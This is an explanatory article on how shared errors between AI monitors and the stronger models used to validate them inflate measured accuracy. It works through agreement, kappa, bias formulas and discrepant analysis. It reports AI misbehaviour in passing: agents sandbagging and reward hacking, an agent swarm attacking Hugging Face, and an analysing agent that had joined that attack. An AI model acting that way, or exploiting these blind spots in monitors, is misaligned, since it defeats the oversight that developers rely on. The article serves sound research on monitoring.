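# Correlated errors between AI monitors and the reference models used to validate them

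## How AI monitors are checked against other models

An AI monitor is a model that reads what another AI system writes or does and flags problems. Before relying on a monitor, developers need to know how often it is right, so they compare its verdicts with correct ones. People normally supply the correct verdicts, but human review is slow and expensive. Developers therefore often use a stronger model's verdicts instead, and count the monitor as right whenever it agrees with that model. However, language models share some mistakes. If the monitor and the stronger model are wrong about a case in the same way, the developer records an error as a success.

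Two sources have correlated errors when they tend to be wrong on the same cases. The mathematics is decades old, and medical researchers use it to judge one imperfect diagnostic test against another. Most measurements of correlated errors in language models date from 2025 and 2026.

### Monitors, graders and weak supervisors

Much monitoring today concerns agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by running commands, editing files and browsing the web. It is now common to use a language model as the monitor, according to *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers at the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI). The monitor may review the agent's actions, its written reasoning, or both.

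Some monitors can stop an action before it happens. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) describes one that OpenAI built into its coding agent, Codex. In the paper's illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside a sandbox, a walled-off environment where the agent needs no permission. A separate agent reviewed the other 720 and refused 7. Codex found a safer route in 4 of those cases and stopped to ask the user in the other 3. Under the older manual setting, all 720 would have interrupted a person.

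Other monitors read the record afterwards, and a large developer may use several in layers. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes (small classifiers that read a model's internal state), a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and a further layer of automated investigation, with human responders at the end. monika_j and Hobbhahn write in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (2026) that AI monitors are now the main oversight of the agents developers run internally, and that developers often build these monitors from their own internal models.

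A grader, often called an LLM judge, scores another model's answers. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) point out in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* that graders mark benchmarks, filter training text, and supply the reward signals that shape a model's behaviour. A weak supervisor is a less capable model whose labels train a more capable one, and the stronger student can become more accurate than its supervisor. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) connect this practice to the hope that models can keep learning from one another on tasks where they already surpass people.

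All three need checking against a reference model, which is the model or pipeline of models whose verdicts count as correct. The term describes a role, so the same model may be the reference in one study and a candidate monitor in another.

### Why a stronger model supplies the labels

The usual reason for checking monitors against other models is the cost of human review. Even a dataset built around human review can leave most of its cases unread. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published 10,919 agent transcripts for testing monitors. Its reviewers confirmed by hand that 1,014 were benign. METR presumed that another 8,229 were benign without that review, and expected about 6% of those labels, or nearly 500, to be wrong.

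Some jobs are too large for the people available. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, and METR investigated. Its team had six days to go through 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026). Hall and Thompson (2026) report in *How reliably can AI audit AI?* that many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (word fragments) and that the analysis used roughly $400,000 in API credits. If each transcript held only one million tokens, or about 750,000 words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need some 65,000 hours to read them all, more than thirty working years. METR (2026) acknowledged that it had to delegate heavily to "often-unreliable AI agents". It also warned, in a passage Hall and Thompson quote, that the model GPT-5.6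 Sol would often uncritically adopt the perspective of the agent whose transcript it was reading. According to Axios, one of the analysing agents had taken part in the attack. The researchers did not believe it had deceived them, but they could not confirm this.

Misses are also hard to detect in routine monitoring. SecurityBrief New Zealand reported that an OpenAI monitor covered tens of millions of internal coding sessions in five months and raised about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts, which staff then reviewed. Such a review can find false alarms but not misses, because nobody reads the sessions that raised no alert. OpenAI did have one check on misses, which was that the monitor had flagged every interaction employees separately reported. This is somewhat reassuring, but it covers only behaviour that an employee happened to notice.

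Human labels also contain errors, and people disagree on hard material. A stronger model can look like a reasonable substitute because it is cheap, fast and, on many tasks, more accurate than the annotators a developer could afford.

### The validation procedure

To validate monitors, a developer usually has a reference model label a set of cases, such as a few thousand agent transcripts, as harmful or harmless. The developer then runs each candidate monitor on the same cases and scores it by how closely its verdicts match those labels. Finally, the developer deploys the candidate with the best score or uses its verdicts to train another model.

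Researchers can label some data without using a model. Apollo Research's *A scalable monitoring research agenda* (2026), from an organisation that builds and tests monitors, separates "verifiable" from "approximate" ground truth. If researchers instruct an agent to carry out a hidden side task, ordinary code can sometimes check whether it did so, and the label is certain. Apollo's main difficulty with this approach is finding enough such tasks. Where code cannot settle the matter, other monitors label the data. Apollo acknowledges that this is circular, because developers need a well-calibrated monitor to produce the labels that would train one. Its answer is to give the labelling monitor far more computing time and information that the deployed monitor lacks, such as the attack strategy behind a transcript.

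How much this kind of advantage helps depends on what the reference model still has to decide. Two papers from January 2026 on detecting model errors gave the reference model different tasks. In *Entropy Sentinel*, a Grok model labelled answers as correct or incorrect and only had to decide whether each one matched the benchmark's own answer. A manual audit of 1,000 labels found 99% agreement with human judgment. *FACTUM*, which concerns false citations, used Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct as a scalable judge to make narrow judgments about whether sources supported the text. Two people then assessed 100 of those judgments. The model agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other, with an average Cohen's kappa of 0.68 compared with 0.71 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level of chance). That still leaves a fair number of disputed labels, and a sample of 100 is too small to show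 whether the detector under test makes errors on the same ones.

The selection step applies to monitoring prompts as well as models. Apollo Research used model-made labels to compare versions of a monitoring prompt, starting with fifteen sections and replacing many of them to see which mattered. Apollo Research's *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026) includes all three steps and ends with a list of recommended judges.

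### Four outcomes for one case

In an invented example, a developer has 1,000 transcripts, of which 100 contain misbehaviour and 900 are harmless. The monitor misses 20 of the bad transcripts and wrongly flags 45 of the harmless ones. The reference model misses 10 and wrongly flags 18. Both make the same error on 20 transcripts, missing 8 and wrongly flagging 12.

| Outcome | Transcripts | What the two verdicts show | What the developer records |
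|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 927 | Agreement | Monitor correct |
| Only the monitor wrong | 45 | Disagreement | Monitor error |
| Only the reference wrong | 8 | Disagreement | Monitor error |
| Both wrong | 20 | Agreement | Monitor correct |

The developer never sees the first two columns. Comparing verdicts reveals 53 disagreements, but the developer can't tell from the verdicts alone which 45 are the monitor's errors and which 8 are the reference model's. Someone could reread all 53 and sort them out in an afternoon. The 20 shared errors are harder to find because they are among 947 agreements and look exactly like the other 927. Gorbett and colleagues make the general point that agreement "conflates joint correctness with shared error".

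In this example the monitor's true accuracy is 93.5%. Its apparent accuracy, the score it gets when the reference model's verdicts count as the truth, is 94.7%.

If two models give yes-or-no verdicts on the same case and both are wrong, they necessarily agree, so comparing them doesn't reveal the error. When there are more options, as in a multiple-choice test, they can be wrong in different ways. Their disagreement then shows that at least one of them is wrong, and the comparison misses the errors only when both give the same wrong answer.

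The case in the bottom row of the table occurs in practice. In *Beyond Consensus* (2025), fourteen language models checked whether labels from other models were valid. They unanimously missed 26% of the invalid labels and unanimously caught only 2%. Together, these percentages rule out independent errors. The 26% alone could come from fourteen independent checkers that each missed 91% of invalid labels, but checkers that poor would practically never all catch the same one. Some invalid labels must therefore have been much harder than others for the whole group.

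### Measures of accuracy and agreement

Sensitivity is the share of truly bad cases that a monitor flags, which in the example is 80 of 100, or 80%. Specificity is the share of harmless cases that it leaves alone, here 855 of 900, or 95%. A monitor that flags more readily catches more bad cases but also raises more false alarms, so its sensitivity rises as its specificity falls. Real monitors have reached similar values. When Hall and Thompson tested AI auditors against METR's human labels and held specificity at 95%, the strongest caught around 80% of sandbagging (an agent hiding what it can do) and nearly all reward hacking (an agent cheating on its task).

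Both measures require the ground truth. Medical researchers usually compare a new test with a "gold standard" that they treat as perfect. Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues (2023) warn in *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models* that the estimates are biased when the standard is imperfect.

Percentage agreement is the share of cases on which two sources give the same verdict, and calculating it requires no ground truth. In the example, the sources agree on 947 of 1,000 cases, or 94.7%. However, Goel and colleagues note that two models with 90% accuracy will agree on at least 81% of cases by chance, because both are usually right.

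Cohen's kappa corrects for one kind of chance agreement. It works out how often two sources would agree if each handed out its verdicts at random, at its usual rate, and then asks how much of the remaining room they fill:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In the example, the monitor flags 12.5% of transcripts and the reference model flags 10.8%, so they would agree on 79.4% by chance, and kappa is 0.74. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026) compared a grader's labels with the researchers' own on 90 responses. The labels matched on 82 (91%), and kappa was 0.813, which implies that about 52% would have matched by chance.

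Kappa is a better measure than raw agreement, but it is calculated only from the models' verdicts, so the 20 shared errors in the example raise it as much as 20 shared correct answers would. A developer who reports a high kappa between a monitor and a reference model has shown that their verdicts are similar, but still has to argue separately that those verdicts are correct.

Error correlation measures the overlap directly: how much more often two models err on the same cases than they would if their errors were independent. Consider only the 100 bad transcripts. The monitor misses 20% and the reference model 10%, so independent errors would coincide on 2% of them. In fact they coincide on 8%. Gorbett and colleagues write the relation as

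joint error rate = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

where p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates and ρ is the correlation. The example gives 0.08 = 0.02 + ρ × 0.4 × 0.3, so ρ is 0.5. The size of the overlap can vary a great deal without any change in either model's accuracy. With error rates of 10% and 5%, Gorbett and colleagues calculate, independent errors coincide on 0.5% of cases, but the overlap can be as high as 5%, when every error of the better model is also an error of the other.

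Two models' errors are conditionally independent if they are uncorrelated among the bad cases and also among the harmless ones. Once the true verdict is known, one model's error doesn't help predict the other's. This assumption is convenient but often poor. Keddie and colleagues explain that in medicine, severe disease is easier for every test to detect, so different tests tend to succeed on the same patients and fail on the same patients. Similarly, a blatant theft of credentials is presumably easier for every AI monitor to detect than a subtle one. Tests that rely on the same underlying mechanism are also unlikely to be independent.

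Calculating ρ requires ground truth, but the developer used a reference model because ground truth was scarce.

### Noise and self-preference

Random noise is a better-known fault in graders that is easy to confuse with shared error. A noisy grader may pass an answer on one run and fail it on the next. A developer can measure this by running the grader again and reduce it by averaging the runs. Averaging does not remove shared error, because a model that reliably misreads a certain kind of case will misread it on every run. In the stability test in *FACTUM*, the labels varied by less than 1.5% when the researchers changed the model's temperature, the setting that controls randomness in its output. That is good evidence of low noise, but it does not show whether the labels are correct. Noise also tends to be easy to notice when two models are compared, because independent random errors in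 either one mostly produce disagreements.

The other fault is self-preference, a grader's tendency to score its own text too highly. Goel and colleagues cite two 2024 papers that documented it, and observe that public leaderboards try to avoid it by leaving the judge out of the rankings. Unlike self-preference, shared error does not depend on who wrote the text. A monitor and a reference model can both misjudge a transcript from a third system or code written by a person. The two faults may sometimes have the same cause, since a grader that holds a false belief will tend to write it down and later mark it as correct. But excluding a grader's own text does not address a false belief it shares with the model that checks it.

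## What agreement with an imperfect reference can prove

How often a monitor disagrees with its reference model depends on how often the monitor is wrong, how often the reference model is wrong, and how often both are wrong on the same case. A developer who compares the two sets of verdicts sees only the disagreement rate and has to guess the other three.

### How shared errors enter the score

Let p_M be the monitor's error rate, p_R the reference model's error rate and J the rate of shared errors, all as shares of the same set of cases. With yes-or-no verdicts, the two models disagree exactly when one is wrong and the other is right. The monitor alone is wrong on p_M − J of the cases, and the reference model alone is wrong on p_R − J. Adding these gives the disagreement rate D:

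D = p_M + p_R − 2J

In the earlier example of 1,000 transcripts, the monitor was wrong on 6.5%, the reference model on 2.8% and both on 2.0%. The formula gives 5.3%, which matches the 53 disagreements.

Apparent accuracy is 1 − D, while true accuracy is 1 − p_M. The difference is the bias:

apparent accuracy − true accuracy = 2J − p_R = J − (p_R − J)

In the last expression, J covers the cases that both models get wrong. The developer counts these as correct, so each one raises the monitor's score by one case. The bracket covers the cases where the monitor is right and the reference model is wrong. The developer counts these as errors, so each one lowers the score by one case. The score is therefore too high if the monitor repeats more than half of the reference model's errors, and too low if it repeats fewer than half. In the example, the monitor repeated 20 of 28 errors, so its measured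 accuracy was 94.7% when its true accuracy was 93.5%.

A monitor that never made a mistake would agree with the reference model only 1 − p_R of the time, where p_R is the reference model's error rate, whereas an exact copy of the reference model would agree 100% of the time. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) faces the same difficulty when a manufacturer compares a new diagnostic test with an older, fallible one. In its *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007), the FDA warns that agreement will be poor if the new test is better than the old one, but also if the old test is fairly accurate and the new one is bad. It sees "no statistical solution" for telling these situations apart.

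### Choosing between two monitors

The bias matters most when a developer uses agreement to pick a monitor. Suppose 100 of 1,000 transcripts are harmful. The reference model catches 80 of them and raises no false alarms. Two candidate monitors also raise no false alarms. Monitor A catches 68 of the 80 that the reference model caught and 17 of the 20 that it missed. Monitor B catches 78 of the 80 and none of the 20.

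| | Monitor A | Monitor B |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the reference model | 97.1% | 99.8% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.81 | 0.99 |
| Harmful transcripts caught | 85 | 78 |
| Caught by the monitor or the reference model | 97 | 80 |

Monitor A disagrees with the reference model on 29 transcripts, including 17 harmful ones that only Monitor A caught. Monitor B disagrees on 2. A developer who chooses by agreement will pick Monitor B, although it catches fewer harmful transcripts, and choosing by kappa gives the same result. This choice is even worse if the developer plans to run the monitor alongside the reference model, because Monitor A would raise the number of harmful transcripts caught from 80 to 97, while Monitor B would add none.

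When a developer compares two candidates against the same reference, p_R cancels out. The less accurate candidate, B, gets the higher score whenever

2(J_B − J_A) > p_B − p_A

Here Monitor B makes 7 more errors than Monitor A but shares 17 more with the reference model. Each shared error means two fewer disagreements than if the monitor and the reference had erred on different cases, so B agrees with the reference on 27 more cases (2 × 17 − 7) despite being less accurate. Trying more candidates doesn't help. A developer who tests fifty versions of a prompt and keeps the one that agrees best is selecting for both accuracy and shared errors, and the agreement score can't show how much each contributed.

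### Apparent sensitivity and specificity

Misses and false alarms have different costs, so medical researchers estimate sensitivity and specificity separately. Subtil, Oliveira and Pacheco (2016), in *The Cost of Not Having a Perfect Reference in Diagnostic Accuracy Studies*, worked out what happens to each when the reference makes mistakes. Let η be the prevalence, meaning the share of cases that are truly bad. Write Se and Sp for sensitivity and specificity, with M for the monitor and R for the reference model. The reference model then flags a share of cases equal to

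F = η Se_R + (1 − η)(1 − Sp_R)

and the monitor's apparent sensitivity, the share of those cases that it also flags, is

apparent Se = [η Se_M Se_R + (1 − η)(1 − Sp_M)(1 − Sp_R) + ηξ + (1 − η)ε] / F

The symbols ξ and ε are covariances. Among the bad cases, ξ is the rate at which both models miss minus the rate at which they would both miss if their errors were independent. Among the harmless cases, ε is the same quantity for false alarms. Apparent specificity has the same form, with the share of cases that both models clear on top and the share that the reference model clears underneath:

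apparent Sp = [η(1 − Se_M)(1 − Se_R) + (1 − η) Sp_M Sp_R + ηξ + (1 − η)ε] / (1 − F)

Subtracting the true sensitivity from the apparent one separates two effects:

bias in Se = [ηξ + (1 − η)ε − (1 − η)(1 − Sp_R)(Se_M + Sp_M − 1)] / F

The subtracted part comes from the reference model's false alarms. When the monitor correctly doesn't flag one of these cases, the developer records a miss. This lowers the apparent sensitivity of any monitor better than chance, and it is the only effect if the two models' errors are independent. If the models tend to err together, the covariance terms raise the apparent sensitivity.

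Monitor A's misses are independent of the reference model's, since it catches 85% of the transcripts that the reference model caught and 85% of those that model missed. Because the reference model raised no false alarms, Monitor A's apparent sensitivity is 68 out of 80, or 85%, which matches its true sensitivity. Its apparent specificity is 98.2% instead of the true 100%, because the 17 transcripts that it caught and the reference model missed are counted as false alarms. Monitor B's apparent sensitivity is 97.5%, but its true sensitivity is 78%.

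In the earlier example, the reference model had 90% sensitivity and 98% specificity. The monitor's true sensitivity was 80%, but its apparent sensitivity was 83.3%. If the two models had made their errors independently, the apparent sensitivity would have been 67.5%. The shared errors therefore raised it by almost 16 points, turning an underestimate into an overestimate.

An imperfect reference can also lower the apparent figure much further. Hawkins, Garrett and Stephenson (1999), in *Some Issues in Resolution using an Imperfect Gold Standard*, cite a hypothetical test whose sensitivity would appear to be 67.1% when it is really 98%. They point out that a reference's errors can cancel by luck, leaving the estimate unbiased.

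### Bias in either direction

Positively correlated errors can make a test look worse or better than it is, although some medical authors have said they always make it look too good. Walter, Macaskill and colleagues (2012) showed this in *Effect of dependent errors in the assessment of diagnostic or screening test*, using a test and a reference that both have sensitivity and specificity of 0.8, with a moderate positive dependence between their errors. The test's estimated sensitivity is too low when the disease is rare and too high when it is common, and the opposite is true of its specificity.

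The formulas above show why. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5 among both the bad and the harmless cases, ξ and ε are each 0.08. At a prevalence of 10%, the reference flags 26% of all cases, and 18 of those 26 percentage points are false alarms. The monitor repeats many of these false alarms, but each one it avoids counts as a miss, which lowers its apparent sensitivity to 69%. Apparent sensitivity rises to 84% at a prevalence of 50% and 89% at 90%. It is too low when prevalence is below one third and too high above that. Apparent specificity falls from 89% to 69% over the same range, and is too high when prevalence is below two thirds and too low above that. Both figures are therefore too high when prevalence is between one third and two thirds. Overall apparent accuracy is 84% at every prevalence, four points above the true 80%.

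Prevalence is a serious problem for monitoring because real misbehaviour is usually rare. If only 1% of transcripts in the earlier example were harmful, instead of 10%, more than two thirds of the transcripts that the reference model flags would be harmless. The monitor's apparent sensitivity would be 28% if the two models' errors were independent and 94% if the monitor repeated all of the reference model's false alarms, although its true sensitivity is 80% in both cases. When misbehaviour is rare, a developer may therefore believe that a score measures how well a monitor finds harmful transcripts when it mostly measures how many of the reference model's false alarms the monitor repeats.

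Developers often add harmful cases to a validation set so that there are enough to count. This makes the reference model's false alarms matter less, but the apparent figures won't carry over to deployment. In an FDA example, the share of the older test's positives that the new test also finds drops from 90.9% to 76.8% when prevalence falls from 23.2% to 7%, even though neither test changes. A manufacturer can't calculate unbiased estimates of sensitivity and specificity by comparing a new test with a fallible one, so the FDA recommends avoiding both words in reports of such comparisons. It prefers "positive percent agreement" and "negative percent agreement", published with the full table of results.

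### How far errors can overlap

Since the bias depends on J, it helps to know what values J can take. J follows from the two error rates and the error correlation ρ by the formula given earlier. Even when ρ is unknown, the error rates set limits on J, which statisticians call the Fréchet bounds:

max(0, p_M + p_R − 1) ≤ J ≤ min(p_M, p_R)

Two models can't share more errors than the better one makes, which sets the upper bound. In the earlier example, with error rates of 10% and 5%, the overlap therefore could not exceed 5%. The lower bound is zero unless the error rates add up to more than 100%.

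These limits make the correlation easy to misread. With error rates of 10% and 5%, ρ can't exceed 0.69, even if the weaker model makes every error the better one makes. A developer who saw 0.69 might think the errors were still fairly independent, when what matters is the share of the better model's errors that the other also makes, and that share could be 100%. Gorbett and colleagues therefore also divide ρ by the largest value the error rates allow.

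A lower error correlation doesn't guarantee fewer shared errors, as Gorbett and colleagues note, because the less correlated model may be wrong more often. Suppose the reference model errs on 10% of cases. A monitor with a 5% error rate and an error correlation of 0.3 with the reference shares errors on about 2.5% of cases. A monitor with a 15% error rate and a correlation of 0.1 shares slightly more, about 2.6%.

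Combining the bounds with the disagreement formula shows what agreement can prove. If a developer has learned p_R by some other means, the monitor's error rate must satisfy

|D − p_R| ≤ p_M ≤ D + p_R

The monitor's true accuracy differs from its apparent accuracy by at most p_R, the reference model's error rate. For a very accurate reference model, this bound may be enough. In the selection example, the reference model errs on 2% of all transcripts, so Monitor B's error rate must lie between 1.8% and 2.2% (its true value is 2.2%), and Monitor A's between 0.9% and 4.9% (its true value is 1.5%). The ranges overlap, so even a developer who knew the reference model's error rate exactly couldn't tell from agreement which monitor was better. Monitor B's narrow range is also less reassuring than it looks, because all of its errors are misses, and an error rate of 2.2% across 1,000 transcripts means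 that it missed 22 of the 100 harmful ones.

### Why verdicts alone cannot reveal shared errors

A developer can't work out J from the pattern of verdicts alone, as Monitor B shows. Monitor B and the reference model both flag 78 transcripts, the reference model alone flags 2, and neither flags the other 920. If 20 of those 920 are harmful, Monitor B has a sensitivity of 78%. The same counts are equally consistent with all 920 being harmless, in which case the reference model is perfect and Monitor B's sensitivity is 97.5%. More transcripts of the same kind wouldn't help, since both explanations predict the same verdicts.

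Adding more models helps only if we assume something about how their errors are related. A latent class model treats the true status of each case as a hidden variable and estimates the prevalence and error rates that best reproduce the observed verdicts. Dawid and Skene (1979) and Hui and Walter (1980) proposed early methods of this kind, which assume conditional independence. Three models can produce eight patterns of verdicts, and because the frequencies of these patterns must add up to one, only seven of them are independent. There are also seven unknowns (one prevalence, three sensitivities and three specificities), so the equations have a solution, which Subtil and colleagues write out.

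The method estimates two models' accuracy from how often they agree. If their errors are independent, they can agree more often than chance only by tracking the truth, so more agreement beyond chance implies higher accuracy. If they share errors, they agree more often without being more accurate, and the method overestimates their accuracy.

Suppose half the cases are bad and each of three models is right on 80% of the bad cases and 80% of the harmless ones. The errors of two of them, a monitor and its reference model, have a correlation of 0.5, while the third model's errors are independent. A latent class model that assumes all three models err independently estimates that the monitor and the reference model are each right 91% of the time and that the third model is right 72% of the time. It therefore underestimates the accuracy of the only model that could have exposed the shared errors.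 It also reproduces the observed frequencies of all eight combinations of verdicts exactly, so a goodness-of-fit check would not detect the problem.

Having more models makes some checks of fit possible, but these perform badly. Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones (2024), in *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, simulated 504,000 data sets with four tests, two of which had dependent errors among diseased patients. They fitted a model that assumed independence and applied three standard tools for finding dependent pairs. The tools identified the right pair only 10% to 12% of the time. Between 50% and 65% of the time, they identified the other two tests, whose errors were independent. A likely reason is that the fitted model overestimates the accuracy of the dependent pair and underestimates that of the other two, which then agree more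 than it predicts. The median overestimate of the dependent tests' sensitivity was 9.4 percentage points, and in some scenarios it approached 40.

Statisticians can build dependence into a latent class model, but they have to restrict its form because the unknowns would otherwise outnumber the data. The verdicts of k AI models provide 2^k − 1 independent numbers, while a latent class model that allows any pattern of dependence has 2^(k+1) − 1 unknowns. Subtil and colleagues cite a 2004 result by Albert and Dodd that latent class models with different forms of dependence can fit the same data equally well and give different estimates of accuracy. The FDA calls this "more troublesome" than the difficulty of verifying the assumptions, and it recommends that manufacturers report results under a range of models.

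Keddie and colleagues are more optimistic. In their simulations, allowing for dependence reduced precision only slightly, and they recommend doing so even when a researcher is unsure whether the tests are dependent. But they simulated four similar tests and a fifth independent of them, and their analysis assumed that independence. Medical researchers can base that assumption on how the tests work, since growing bacteria in a dish is a different process from detecting antibodies in blood. It is much harder to say in advance that one language model's errors are unrelated to another's. Gorbett and colleagues criticize estimators of this kind in general for failing when models share errors, although they also find that pairs of opposite claims can expose some shared errors without labels.

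### Composite references

Another approach is to try to build a better reference by combining several imperfect ones. Medical researchers call the result a composite reference standard. Under an "or" rule, a case counts as bad if any component flags it, and under an "and" rule, only if all of them do. Schiller, van Smeden and colleagues studied the "or" rule in *Bias due to composite reference standards in diagnostic accuracy studies* (2015). Adding components raises the composite's sensitivity but lowers its specificity, unless every component has perfect specificity. They found that the composite may be no better than a single imperfect reference, and that dependence between the composite and the new test can inflate the test's apparent accuracy.

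The same applies to a reference pipeline made of several language models. If the monitor shares errors with one of the components, some of those errors will pass into the combined verdict. An "and" rule, which flags a case only when every component flags it, makes false alarms rarer, but the pipeline then misses every case that any one component misses.

### Discrepant analysis

In discrepant analysis, researchers run the new test and the reference on every case, then apply a third test, the resolver, only where the two disagree. They accept the result where the two agree. Newer chlamydia tests could detect infections that older cultures missed, and it was unfair to count those detections as false alarms. Re-examining the disputed samples seemed a cheap way to correct this.

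The FDA rejects the method as "a more complicated wrong solution" and illustrates the problem with 220 patients. The new test and the older one agree on 211, or 95.9%. Checking the other 9 with a perfect resolver shows that the new test was right on 8. Correcting the older test's results in those 8 cases raises agreement to 219 out of 220, or 99.5%. But both tests were wrong on 7 of the 211 patients they agreed on, and those errors remain because the resolver was used only on disagreements. The corrected table implies that the new test has a sensitivity of 97.8%, but its true sensitivity is 86.3%.

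Because the resolver examines only disagreements, its corrections can raise agreement but never lower it. The FDA points out that even a coin flip would improve the result, and here it would raise agreement to about 98% on average. Statisticians also object that the new test's results partly determine which cases the resolver examines, and therefore the truth against which researchers score the test. According to the FDA, there is no known valid way to estimate sensitivity and specificity by resolving only the disagreements, even with a perfect resolver.

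After a perfect resolver has settled every disagreement, the only errors still counted against the monitor are those it made alone, p_M − J, so its resolved accuracy is too high by J. By the disagreement formula, its original score was off by 2J − p_R. Resolution therefore makes the estimate worse whenever the monitor shares more than a third, but not all, of the reference model's errors. If it shares all of them, resolution changes nothing. In the FDA's example, the new test shared 7 of the older test's 15 errors. Its true accuracy was 96.4%, but resolution moved the estimate from 95.9% to 99.5%.

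Below a third, discrepant analysis can do fairly well. Subtil and colleagues found that, apart from a few limited cases, it gave the best results of the methods they compared in one setting with independent errors. The new test had 90% sensitivity and specificity, two reference tests each had 60% sensitivity and 95% specificity, and 10% of patients had the disease. The first two columns below apply their formulas to that setting. The last two set the covariance between the new test and the first reference to half its maximum, while the second reference remains independent and resolves their disagreements.

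| Method | Sensitivity, independent errors | Specificity, independent errors | Sensitivity, shared errors | Specificity, shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| One reference | 55.7% | 86.4% | 77.9% | 89.0% |
| Composite, "and" rule | 85.3% | 84.7% | 92.6% | 85.0% |
| Composite, "or" rule | 49.1% | 88.5% | 61.0% | 90.9% |
| Discrepant analysis | 93.8% | 89.5% | 97.4% | 91.6% |

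With independent errors, discrepant analysis comes within four points of the truth on both measures, whereas a single reference understates sensitivity by 34 points. With shared errors, discrepant analysis overstates sensitivity by more than seven points. Subtil and colleagues suggest that the method may be acceptable in fields where overestimating performance is less alarming than in medicine. AI monitoring doesn't seem to be such a field, since an overestimate could lead a developer to rely on a monitor that misses more than expected.

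Some medical researchers still use a form of the method. *Evaluation of the high-throughput RespiV PlexPlus multiplex assay* (2026) compared two tests for respiratory viruses, retested only the samples on which they disagreed, and used a two-out-of-three vote as the standard for both. When the original tests agreed, their result already had two of the three votes, so any error they shared became part of the standard. *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel* (2023) took a more cautious approach, investigating disagreements and reporting the findings without changing the performance figures.

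### Sending only disagreements to people

When a developer has people review only the cases where a monitor and its reference model disagree, this is discrepant analysis with people resolving the disagreements. If the reviewers are right, each correction improves a label, and reviewing disagreements is a sensible use of their limited time. But it is a mistake to then recompute the monitor's agreement with the corrected labels and report it as accuracy.

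In the selection example, reviewers would find that Monitor A was right in 17 of its 29 disputes with the reference model. Its resolved score would rise from 97.1% to 98.8%. The reference model was right in both of its disputes with Monitor B, so Monitor B would stay at 99.8% and still be selected.

The developer can still choose correctly from the same reviews by subtracting the disputes each monitor lost from those it won. Shared errors count equally against the monitor and the reference model, so they don't affect the difference between them. Monitor A won 17 disputes and lost 12, so it made 5 fewer errors than the reference model. Monitor B won none and lost 2, so it made 2 more than the reference model. Monitor A therefore made 7 fewer errors than Monitor B, which is the true difference. This method treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad, but it doesn't require an estimate of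 J.

The developer can't recover the total number of errors either monitor made this way, or the ratio between the totals. In the FDA's example, the new test made 8 errors and the older one made 15, even though the new test won 8 of the 9 disputes, which might suggest that it made about an eighth as many errors.

Review of disagreements is also least effective when errors overlap most. Gorbett and colleagues measure its coverage as the share of the more accurate model's errors that the other model exposes by disagreeing:

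coverage = 1 − J / min(p_M, p_R)

At error rates of 10% and 5%, coverage is 90% if the errors are independent and zero if they overlap completely. Reviewing Monitor A's disputes would reveal 17 of the 20 harmful transcripts that the reference model missed, while reviewing Monitor B's would reveal none. Monitor B would produce only 2 disputes, which the developer would probably take as a further sign that it was good. To find the 20 missed transcripts, someone would have to check at least a sample of the cases on which Monitor B and the reference model agreed.

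## How often models from different families make the same mistakes

Most measurements of shared error come from benchmarks, which are sets of questions with known answers, because comparing two models' verdicts can't reveal the errors they share. On multiple-choice benchmarks, some researchers measure how often two models fail on the same question. Others measure how often the models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Two wrong yes-or-no verdicts always match, so for monitors the important figure is how often both models fail on the same case.

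### Matching wrong answers

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used the published results of 349 models on 12,032 questions from a Hugging Face leaderboard, and of 71 models on 14,042 questions from HELM, a Stanford leaderboard. The Hugging Face models were open, and many had been adapted by individuals from a developer's base model. HELM also covered proprietary models from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time on Hugging Face and 60% of the time on HELM. Models choosing at random among the wrong options would have matched about 13% of the time on Hugging Face, where most questions have ten options, and 33% of the time on HELM, where questions have four. Every pair of models on Hugging Face and 97.5% of pairs on HELM matched more often than chance.

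Some of these matches are easy to explain because the models are related. A Llama model that can read images gave the same wrong answer as its text-only relative 97% of the time. Other matches are harder to explain. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 were both wrong on about 22% of the questions, and they gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of those. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement connecting the two. A developer who paired them because they came from different companies would have been using two nearly identical models.

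The researchers then ran a regression to see which characteristics of a pair of models were associated with more matching. The last row of the table adds the three accuracy terms for a pair in which both models are one standard deviation more accurate than average.

| | Hugging Face | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Typical unrelated pair | 39.8% | 60.2% |
| Same company | +6.6 points | +2.2 points |
| Same base architecture | +7.6 points | No data |
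| Both models more accurate | +5.0 points | +13.6 points |

On HELM, accuracy mattered about six times as much as having the same developer. On Hugging Face, having the same developer or base architecture mattered slightly more than accuracy. The regressions explained 34% of the variation between pairs of models on Hugging Face and 61% on HELM, so a good deal of the variation comes from factors that a developer couldn't learn from a model's description.

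These match rates overstate how much a comparison would miss, since they leave out every question that only one model got wrong. An appendix to the same paper includes those questions and finds that, on both leaderboards, a typical pair of unrelated models gave the same wrong answer on 24% of the questions that at least one of them got wrong. Comparing their answers would have exposed a mistake on the other 76%. But if the two models had given the same answer whenever both were wrong, as they must with yes-or-no verdicts, the 24% would have been roughly 40% on HELM and 60% on Hugging Face.

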